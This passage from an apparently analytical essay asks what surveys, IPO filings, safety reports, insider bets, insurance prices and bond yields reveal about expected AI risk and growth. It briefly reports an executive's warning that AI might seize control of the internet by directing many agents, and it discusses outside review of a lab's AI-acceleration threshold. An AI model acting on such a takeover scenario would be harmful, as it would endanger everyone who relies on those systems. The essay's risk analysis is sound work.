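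The explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. Anthropic's staff differ from the public in what they have seen, what they own, the work they do and why they took the job. Programmers may expect AI to do most of their work simply because AI is good at programming. The staff's forecast implies economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public's. Anthropic published the results ten days before it filed to sell shares to the public, and a forecast of such high growth could attract investors.

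A better comparison group would be people who use the same models for similar work but don't own part of the company. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI models can complete, surveyed people about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The typical answer was a factor of 2 in March 2026, and the typical forecast for a year later was 2.5. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined.

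METR suspects this is because its staff were thinking of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. It doesn't attribute this to money. Its early look at respondents' published work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. So knowledge can make people more cautious as well as more optimistic. To measure the effect of stock ownership alone, a company would have to compare employees who do the same job with the same models but own very different amounts of stock. I know of no company that has published such a comparison.

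### Which way a company would bend its warnings

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger of AI and to play it down, whereas it is fairly clear which way they would like to exaggerate revenue or test scores. Warnings about danger may frighten customers, invite regulation and give lawyers something to quote after an accident. But warning that a product could threaten humanity also implies that it is very powerful, and may make the company look like the responsible choice. Strict rules could also burden smaller rivals more than the companies that helped to write them.

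In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the prospectus a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) wrote that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both could be right if Anthropic benefits from mentioning catastrophe but would be hurt by dwelling on it.

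Readers who want to use the warnings as forecasts can correct for a bias only if they know what it is. In the earlier example, a reader who knew that the enthusiast overstated every chance by 30 points could subtract those points. A reader who doesn't know whether an executive's 10% chance of disaster is too high or too low can't make such a correction, and has no settled questions from which to find out.

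Some warnings can at least be checked. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six months to a year AI might become able to seize control of the whole internet by directing many agents at once. That period ends in September 2027, but critics and supporters may still disagree about whether a model that never tried to do this could have done it.

### Interviews, filings and safety reports

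An executive who makes a bad prediction in an interview faces almost no penalty. But under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out something material, and they don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. The law's special protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

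Companies are penalized mainly for leaving risks out, so they list many. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the Anthropic filing that Ortutay describes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But length is a poor measure of danger, because the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to threaten human survival.

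Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that advanced AI developed or run without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but gives no probability. A company that privately put the chance at 0.1% could include the same warning as one that put it at 20%, and their lawyers would probably advise both to include it.

Suppose a company that thinks the risk is high would include the warning 99% of the time, and one that thinks it is low would include it 90% of the time. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability that the company thinks the risk is high from 50% to about 52% on seeing the warning. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result. Anthropic's omission of the warning would have been more informative than its inclusion.

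Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond the capacity or expertise of one insurer, or of the whole insurance industry. This claim is easier to test than one about extinction because outsiders can examine the insurance market. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But insurance can fall short because of a policy's terms as well as its size, and neither kind of shortfall shows how likely a catastrophe is.

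Safety reports contain more numbers, and a few outsiders can compare those numbers with private evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to keep it safe. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

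The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report, which METR read, differed from the public one. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible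 but left readers with the wrong impression.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Here Anthropic understated how fast AI was advancing rather than hyping it. An executive may gain both from predicting rapid progress to investors and from reporting slightly slower progress under a policy with a threshold at two.

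Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Staff who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Individual speed differs from company speed, since an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for a training run, but the gap shows how far a worker's impression can be from the pace of the whole company.

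Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. METR has an interest in being invited back, although it has criticised the company openly. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

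In its October prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and in an amended filing on 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Legal liability and an outside reviewer may both have encouraged the change, but so may new evidence, and we can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered.

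### Employees who bet

An employee who trades on confidential information has a strong incentive to be right and doesn't need to impress anyone. The best-documented case at an AI company is that of the dismissed OpenAI employee discussed earlier. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired.

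Other OpenAI employees may also have traded on inside information. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that analysts flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 newly created accounts bet $309,486 on Polymarket. The timing suggests inside knowledge, but a new account doesn't prove that its owner worked at OpenAI, and outsiders also trade on rumours.

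Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". The argument has some force, because if an employee who knows the launch date buys "yes" at 40 cents, the price rises and everyone else's forecast improves. But the employee's profit comes from other traders, who may stop trading if they expect to face insiders often, as the no-trade theorem implies. An employee who can delay a launch could also bet on the delay and then cause it.

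The known and suspected trades also concern events a few days or weeks away. An OpenAI engineer can know when a browser will launch, but nobody at OpenAI has inside information showing what AI will do to the world in 2040. Even an employee with good reason to fear a catastrophe would find it hard to profit from betting on one.

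## What insurers' prices and refusals say about AI risk

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices should reflect a fairly careful forecast. Many insurers have recently asked for permission to stop covering AI. Whether this shows that they think AI is very dangerous depends on how they set prices and why they refuse coverage.

### From a premium to a probability

A premium has three parts. The expected loss is the average amount the insurer expects to pay in claims. Expenses include staff, brokers and taxes. The risk premium compensates the insurer for the chance of a year much worse than average. If expenses take a fixed share of the premium, then

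premium = (expected loss + risk premium) / (1 − expense share).

Suppose a company wants cover for a $10 million loss that has a 1% chance of happening within a year. The expected loss is $100,000. If the insurer wants another $40,000 for bearing the risk and spends 30% of its premiums on expenses, it will charge $200,000. A reader who divided the premium by the amount of cover would estimate the chance of loss at 2%, twice the true figure.

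A reader who knows what share of premiums usually goes on claims (the loss ratio) can estimate the chance of a loss more precisely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the usual target at 40% to 60%, which would give a chance of 0.8% to 1.2% in this example. But most policies cover losses of many sizes, and the same $200,000 premium would also fit a 10% chance of a $1 million loss.

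### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds are easier to interpret. An insurer that wants protection against a hurricane raises, say, $100 million from investors and puts it in a safe account. The investors earn the interest on the account plus a spread from the insurer. If a hurricane of the specified kind strikes during the bond's term, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back after a few years.

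The spread is typically two to four times the expected loss, so a spread of 4% a year implies an expected loss of 1% to 2% a year. If a qualifying hurricane always wipes out the whole bond, the yearly chance of such a hurricane is also 1% to 2%. If it usually wipes out half, the chance is 2% to 4%.

*Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds* (Braun, 2016) examined nearly every catastrophe bond issued between June 1997 and December 2012 and confirmed that expected loss influenced the spread most. *Modelling Catastrophe Bond Pricing*, by Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul, found that spreads also follow the reinsurance market, where insurers buy their own insurance. When capital is scarce, a spread can rise from 4% to 6% even if no one thinks hurricanes have become more likely.

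The expected loss in these calculations comes from a risk model, and investors can see the figure before they buy, so the price is not an independent forecast. Investors with millions of dollars at stake start from an estimate by modellers who are paid whether or not the hurricane happens.

The models have been reasonably accurate so far. Tomunen (2021) found that actual losses were very close to the modelled ones, though with large standard errors. One analysis by the consulting firm Lane Financial, described in Artemis' *Modelled expected loss figures for catastrophe bonds close to reality*, also found a close match, while another, described in Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag*, found that losses were lower than the models predicted. Insurers recovered only 3% from their bonds between 1997 and 2023, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Cat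 bond sponsor recovery rate was 3% from 1997 to 2023*. If that is a share of all the money investors put in, and a typical bond lasts three years, losses averaged about 1% a year.

Even 27 years is a short record for rare events. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 76% chance of not happening in that time. If the yearly chance is 3%, there is still a 44% chance that it won't happen. Hurricane modellers can at least draw on long weather records, but nobody has a comparable history of AI catastrophes.

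### Prices for new risks

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI, because insurers began selling it with little data. In 2017 the WannaCry computer attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion. Yet the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, was only 32.4% that year. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had priced large attacks fairly well, but also suggests that a ratio below 40% can mean premiums are too high. An estimate that half of premiums would go on claims would have been more than 50% too high.

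In 2020 and 2021, claims rose sharply and insurers quickly raised their prices. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved office workers onto poorly protected home networks, and points out that loss ratios later returned to normal. That explanation is plausible, but insurers pricing a new risk are supposed to allow for surprises that hit many customers at once. Cyber premiums seem to have been too high before claims rose and too low when they did.

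Insurers did much worse on terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers had charged nothing extra because they had hardly considered an attack on that scale, not because they had studied the risk and found it negligible.

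Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain risks competently once they have recognised them, but fail badly with risks they haven't thought of. Life insurers, for example, model epidemics and came through Covid fairly well, while firms insuring businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers have noticed AI, but they may not have thought of the particular accident that eventually happens. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, and so has an interest in showing that insurers can price new risks.

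### Where the insurer's losses stop

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI accident that does $500 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $500 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital that had promised to pay for all of it would go bankrupt after the first $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. In general, an insurer with capital *K*, facing a loss *L* with probability *p*, expects to lose

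*p* × min(*L*, *K*).

Once the damage exceeds an insurer's capital, a worse disaster doesn't raise the insurer's expected loss. If the insurer has $10 billion in capital, a reader who knew the usual markup could use the premium to work out the chance of a loss of at least $10 billion, but not how much larger the loss might be. Two such insurers could both put that chance at 0.1%, even if one thought the damage would almost always stop at $20 billion and the other thought half of such accidents would end in human extinction. They would have the same expected loss and could charge the same premium.

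In practice the cut-off comes much sooner, because insurers limit what each policy pays. With a $50 million limit, the accident in the example adds $50,000 a year to the expected loss, which ordinary claims could easily hide.

Buyers also have a limit beyond which insurance makes little financial sense. A company worth $5 billion has little reason to insure against a $500 billion liability, because it would be bankrupt long before it had paid. Anthropic's warning to investors about the insurance industry's capacity also concerned this kind of limit.

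### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best test of whether insurers can forecast a technological disaster, because outsiders worked out the risk implied by the premiums before a serious accident happened.

American insurers were reluctant to cover reactors in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they provided $60 million of cover per reactor, the government provided another $500 million, and the owner was not liable for anything above the total. Wood explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that Congress assumed private insurers were overestimating the danger.

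In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, used premiums to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of cover on a typical reactor. The price of each further million fell until cover reached $40 million, then stayed at $1,000 up to the limit of $95 million. A high layer of cover pays out only if the damage gets that far, so its price reflects an estimate of how likely that is. Expenses took 42% of the $1,000 premium, leaving $580 for each $1 million of possible claims. That implies a 0.058% chance of damage that high, or about 1 in 1,700 per reactor per year. The premium for the first $1 million implied a 1 in 53 chance of an accident causing that much damage.

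The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was far more optimistic. Its figures implied that an accident causing $25 million of damage would happen only once in 33,000 reactor-years. In March 1979, after about 500 reactor-years, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and insurers settled damage claims for $25 million. By coincidence, Denenberg had presented his estimate at a licensing hearing for the same plant.

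The premium for cover at that level had implied a chance of about 1 in 1,060. Wood concludes that the insurers underestimated the risk slightly, by a factor of about two, and the government by a factor of 66. A single accident can't establish a rate that precisely. But the chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years would be 38% if the insurers' figure were right and 1.5% if the government's were, so the accident is fairly strong evidence against the government's figure.

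Trout also cites a 1981 report, *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues), which he reads as showing that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. He calls this telling evidence of their accuracy in advance. But the report used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. Denenberg's estimate is the better test of foresight because it came before the accident.

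Chernick and colleagues also rejected Denenberg's method. Every reactor owner had to buy all the liability cover available, so the insurers had no clear reason to price each layer by its own risk. Chernick's team used the average premium instead and obtained a rate of between 1 in 353 and 1 in 277 for large liability claims, before adjusting for things like refunds and investment income. The two estimates cover different years and accidents, so they don't strictly conflict, but different reasonable assumptions can evidently produce quite different probabilities from insurers' prices.

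Insurers also had a minimum price. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Insurers charged exactly that for every layer above $40 million, although damage of $90 million must be less likely than damage of $50 million. The figure of 1 in 1,700 may therefore reflect the least they would accept for any risk, and the price could have been the same if they had privately put the chance at 1 in 100,000. With a similar minimum for AI cover, prices would not show when insurers thought a catastrophe was very unlikely.

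Insurers refused to sell cover above $95 million at any price. Wood suggests that they may have been unable to spread such an unusual risk, since an early accident would come before they had collected enough premiums to pay for it. They can't have refused because they thought an accident above $95 million was more likely than one above $50 million, since every accident above $95 million is also above $50 million.

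Insurers could probably have afforded to offer more cover. Chernick and colleagues calculated that if a single accident in 1980 had used up all the liability and property cover available, the American insurers' share would have been well under 1% of the industry's net worth. So a limit on cover shows how much insurers chose to risk, which can be far less than their capital.

### AI cover in late 2026

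Most American businesses have general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Until recently these policies typically did not mention AI, so they covered accidents involving it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from finished products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

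*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to adopt the ISO exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no insurance product approved by state regulators replaced the lost cover.

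More than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion. AIG has no current plans to use its own. Phillips (2026) also notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that some of the insurers that filed have not put their exclusions into effect. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler expects it to remain unclear how widely insurers are using the exclusions at least until businesses renew their policies.

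Some insurers do sell AI cover. Armilla AI, backed by two Lloyd's of London syndicates, insures businesses for up to $25 million each against AI errors and poor performance. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if a model's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target. Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June.

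The largest AI developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic's copyright settlement cost. We can't work out the probability of a claim from any of these limits. An insurer might offer only $50 million because it thinks a claim is likely, or because it doesn't want to risk more than that on one customer.

### Other reasons to refuse

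A high risk is not a good reason to refuse cover if the insurer knows how high it is. Someone with a 20% chance of losing $1 million can buy insurance from a company that charges enough. Insurers have at least four reasons to exclude AI other than high risk.

One reason insurers may refuse to cover AI risks is that many customers could claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims, costing $100 million, and will almost never have more than 25. If the losses would instead all come from a fault in an AI model that every customer uses, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000 claims costing $10 billion. The average cost is still $100 million and each customer's risk is still 1%, but an insurer with $1 billion of capital can safely sell the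 policies only if the losses are independent. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford one developer's mistake causing "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Insurers also lack data. CSIS cites a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, whose answers mostly rested on opinion because insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI. The claims so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so an average would mean very little. Uncertainty raises premiums even when the best guess of the risk is low. If three insurers estimate a 3% risk at 1%, 3% and 5%, the one that guessed 1% will win the customer with a premium that is too low. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that insurers add a margin to protect themselves against this.

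The law is also unclear, and an insurer has to predict who will pay for an accident as well as how often accidents will happen. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which leaves many losses with the business using the model. Courts are still deciding when such a business is responsible for what its software does.

Insurers may be excluding AI from old policies so they can charge for it in new ones. They did this with cyber attacks, which they removed from general policies while building a separate market for cyber insurance. An insurer that has been covering AI by accident and without charge has a reason to exclude it even if it thinks the risk is modest.

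The pattern of exclusions helps distinguish these explanations from the idea that insurers simply find AI dangerous. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL began covering some generative AI risks for companies that build or run their own models, but not for businesses that use services such as ChatGPT. If danger were the main concern, we might expect the opposite, since building a model seems riskier than using one to write emails. CSIS points out that an insurer can inspect a customer's own model but not one that belongs to someone else. Correlated losses would also explain the pattern, because thousands of businesses share ChatGPT.

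Insurers have some evidence of growing risk. American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base. But in October 2026 John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers want insurers to keep offering cover, so Doyle has a reason to stress this. These lawsuits and claims are mostly about things like copyright and defamation. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it would exclude claims over a misleading advertisement as well as claims over a catastrophe.

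### How far to trust insurers as forecasters

The nuclear record is the best argument for taking insurers' prices seriously. Nuclear insurers had money at stake, disagreed with an official study, and were much closer to the truth. Insurers can also learn which customers are riskier. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactors, inspects each site and adds surcharges for poor safety. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the nuclear regulator's findings. An insurer that inspected AI companies could usefully rank them by risk even if its overall price were wrong.

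AI insurers may not inspect their customers carefully. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and did little to check their customers' security. They doubt that insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a reply that insurance could reduce harm if governments intervene to shape the market. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, careful and reckless companies will pay similar premiums, so the premiums won't help anyone tell them apart.

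Reactors are also much easier to insure than AI. The United States has roughly a hundred of them, at known sites and under one regulator, and each accident happens in one place. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and their customers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Liability policies usually last a year, after which the insurer can raise the price or decline to renew. A premium for 2027 may therefore contain a good estimate of that year's risk, but the insurer doesn't need to estimate the risk in 2040 to set it.

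Governments could make insurers' prices more informative by requiring AI developers to buy much larger policies. Trout proposed this in 2024, with developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed cap, and suggested that raising the cap far above $200 billion would do little to make them more careful. If insurers could raise $200 billion in capital, the price of the last million dollars of cover would include an estimate of the chance of a disaster causing at least that much damage. The price would not show how much of that chance came from human extinction, because insurers would owe the same amount either way.

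## What bond and stock prices say about AI risk

An insurer can reconsider its price every year, but the interest rate on a 30-year government bond is fixed at the start, so it should depend partly on what investors expect AI to do over those three decades. Standard theory implies that expecting either an economic boom or human extinction would raise interest rates, however, so it is hard to tell from the rates which of the two investors expect.

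### From beliefs to interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a euro now or lend it for a year.

Impatience raises the interest rate lenders need. If they value spending 1% less just because it comes a year later, they need 1% interest to make up for it. A chance of extinction has the same effect. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment, lenders need about another 1%.

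Expected growth also raises the rate, because an extra euro matters less to a richer person. The size of the effect depends on risk aversion, *c*. When *c* is 2, each 1% rise in a person's spending makes an extra euro about 2% less valuable to them. A lender who expects to spend 2% more next year therefore needs about 4% interest to lend a euro now.

Uncertainty about the future lowers interest rates. An extra euro gains more value in a bad year than it loses in an equally good one, so people who are uncertain save more and accept a lower return.

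Let *d* stand for impatience, *h* for the yearly chance of extinction, *g* for expected growth in spending and *v* for the variance of that growth. If growth (measured in logarithms) follows a bell curve, an extra euro next year is worth on average exp(−*cg* + ½*c*²*v*) times as much as a euro today to someone who is still alive. Lending is just worthwhile when

exp(*r* − *d* − *h* − *cg* + ½*c*²*v*) = 1.

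The terms in the bracket must then add up to zero, so

*r* = *d* + *h* + *gc* − ½*c*²*v*.

If *c* is 2, impatience is 1%, expected growth is 1.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and there is no extinction risk, the real rate is 1 + 3 − 0.08, or 3.92%. Adding one percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate to 4.92%, and so does adding half a point of expected growth. Someone who sees only the rate therefore can't tell whether investors have come to expect a higher risk of extinction or faster growth.

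Interest rates have an advantage over an ordinary bet on extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet. People who expect the world to end can gain by spending now instead of saving, and if enough of them do so, rates rise.

### What low rates rule out

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. That November, their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) defined the two outcomes they had in mind as human extinction and growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy. If risk aversion is 1 and impatience is 1%, growth of 1% a year per person implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

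The argument works only if expected growth affects interest rates in practice, and some earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues thought those studies had measured expected inflation badly, by extrapolating from past inflation. They instead used surveys in 89 countries in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years. To estimate real interest rates, they subtracted the inflation forecast and an estimate of default risk from each country's ten-year bond yield. Real rates were higher in countries and periods with higher expected growth, and they tended to rise when expected growth rose. Inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, gave similar results without requiring an inflation estimate.

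*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) reports that the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper, from June 2026, also finds higher medium-term real rates where growth turns out to be faster. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary growth but weaker evidence about AI, because no country in the sample can have expected anything like 30% growth a year for a decade. In the 2023 version, Chow and colleagues left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, which is how a sudden belief in transformative AI would show up. They report that the results mostly remained significant with those cases included.

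Growth might also fail to raise interest rates. If AI produced new goods that people badly wanted, such as treatments that greatly extended their lives, an extra euro could stay valuable however rich they became. It could also stay valuable if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours and everyone gets richer together. Neither exception applies to extinction, so low rates are slightly better evidence against extinction than against rapid growth.

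Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, gives the American 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. Halperin now takes this only as a sign that markets do not confidently expect 30% growth within the next five or ten years, or perhaps even 20. He thinks 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, and that a rapid acceleration later is quite possible.

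Even this is compatible with a sizeable chance of an extreme outcome. An extra euro would be worth almost nothing in a world of unlimited abundance or after extinction, so a chance of either has the same effect on the price of a 30-year bond. The table shows how much that chance would add to the yearly real rate.

| Chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
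|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 30% | 1.19 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points |

If the March 2026 rate of 2.75% would have been 1.5% without AI, the 1.25-point difference would correspond to a 31% chance that money becomes worthless. If the rate would have been the same without AI, the implied chance is zero. Nobody knows what it would have been, since government borrowing and monetary policy also affect it. We also couldn't tell from the rate whether investors gave extinction a 1% chance or none.

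In the first half of 2026, forecasters raised the real policy rate they expected in America a year ahead from about 0.7% to 1%, according to Haver Analytics. The increase could have many causes and is far too small to suggest that they expect explosive growth.

### Yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed when news about AI arrived, so they did not need to know what rates would have been without it. They listed 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors had treated each release as a step towards a boom or extinction, yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) should have risen.

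Yields instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 2%, which is a large move in such a big market. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some of the news may have leaked, since outsiders sometimes get early access to a model, as METR did with GPT-4.5.

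Many other things moved bond prices in those years, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the change could be due to chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and counted how many sets showed an equally large change. In a second test, they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of different bonds tested. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if AI releases had no effect.

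| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasters expected AI later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all releases, the evidence is decent over the shorter period and weak over the longer one. The p-values are higher over the longer period partly because that test had to exclude releases after 7 July 2025.

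The forecasters in the lower rows are unpaid volunteers on Metaculus, more than 1,900 of whom have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. Their median predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the 30 releases and later around the other 13. Almost all the convincing evidence that yields fell comes from the 17 releases around which the date moved earlier.

The fall in yields around those 17 releases was fairly robust. Removing any one release made little difference, and removing two or three didn't change the direction, though the result sometimes lost statistical significance. The fall in long-term yields also remained significant after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It was unusual even compared with yield changes around dates when central bankers met or the government published inflation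 figures.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. Over the shorter period, yields tended to fall more when the date moved further towards the present. The rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.59 for 10- to 20-year Treasuries, and the corrected p-value for all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer period, the correlation for the same Treasuries was below 0.2 and could easily have been due to chance.

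So the volunteers' revisions helped to distinguish the releases that moved the bond market from those that didn't, even though the volunteers had no money at stake. Random revisions could have done this only by luck. Investors need not have looked at Metaculus, since both groups could have been reacting to the same reports. The result also doesn't show that the volunteers' predicted date is right. Their accuracy on settled questions would be a better way to judge that.

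The link between yields and the direction of the Metaculus forecast may not hold for other models. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases and found no consistent link. Instead, yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after releases of open models, which people can download and modify. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

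Andrews and Farboodi's 30 release dates are all for closed models. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which publish open models, yields still fell mainly around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward, but the evidence was weaker. The Metaculus result is therefore promising for closed models but unproven for AI releases in general.

### When money would be worthless

Yields can fall because investors come to think extinction or unlimited abundance is less likely. Bonds are then more likely to pay out when money is still useful, so people will pay more for them.

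To check whether this explains the whole fall, Andrews and Farboodi compared two government bonds that mature on the same date, one ordinary and one inflation-linked. Suppose the ordinary bond would cost 50 cents and the inflation-linked one 60 cents if money were certain to stay useful. If investors see a 10% chance that money will become worthless, they will pay only 45 and 54 cents. Both prices fall by a tenth and their ratio stays at five to six, so a change in the chance of money becoming worthless can't alter the ratio by itself.

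The ratio changed around the releases, as ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. The changes were at least marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Investors must therefore have revised their views about worlds in which money still matters, perhaps by expecting less long-run inflation. They may also have revised the chance of extinction or abundance, because the test rules out only the possibility that this chance was all they revised.

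### Slower growth, fewer extremes or something else

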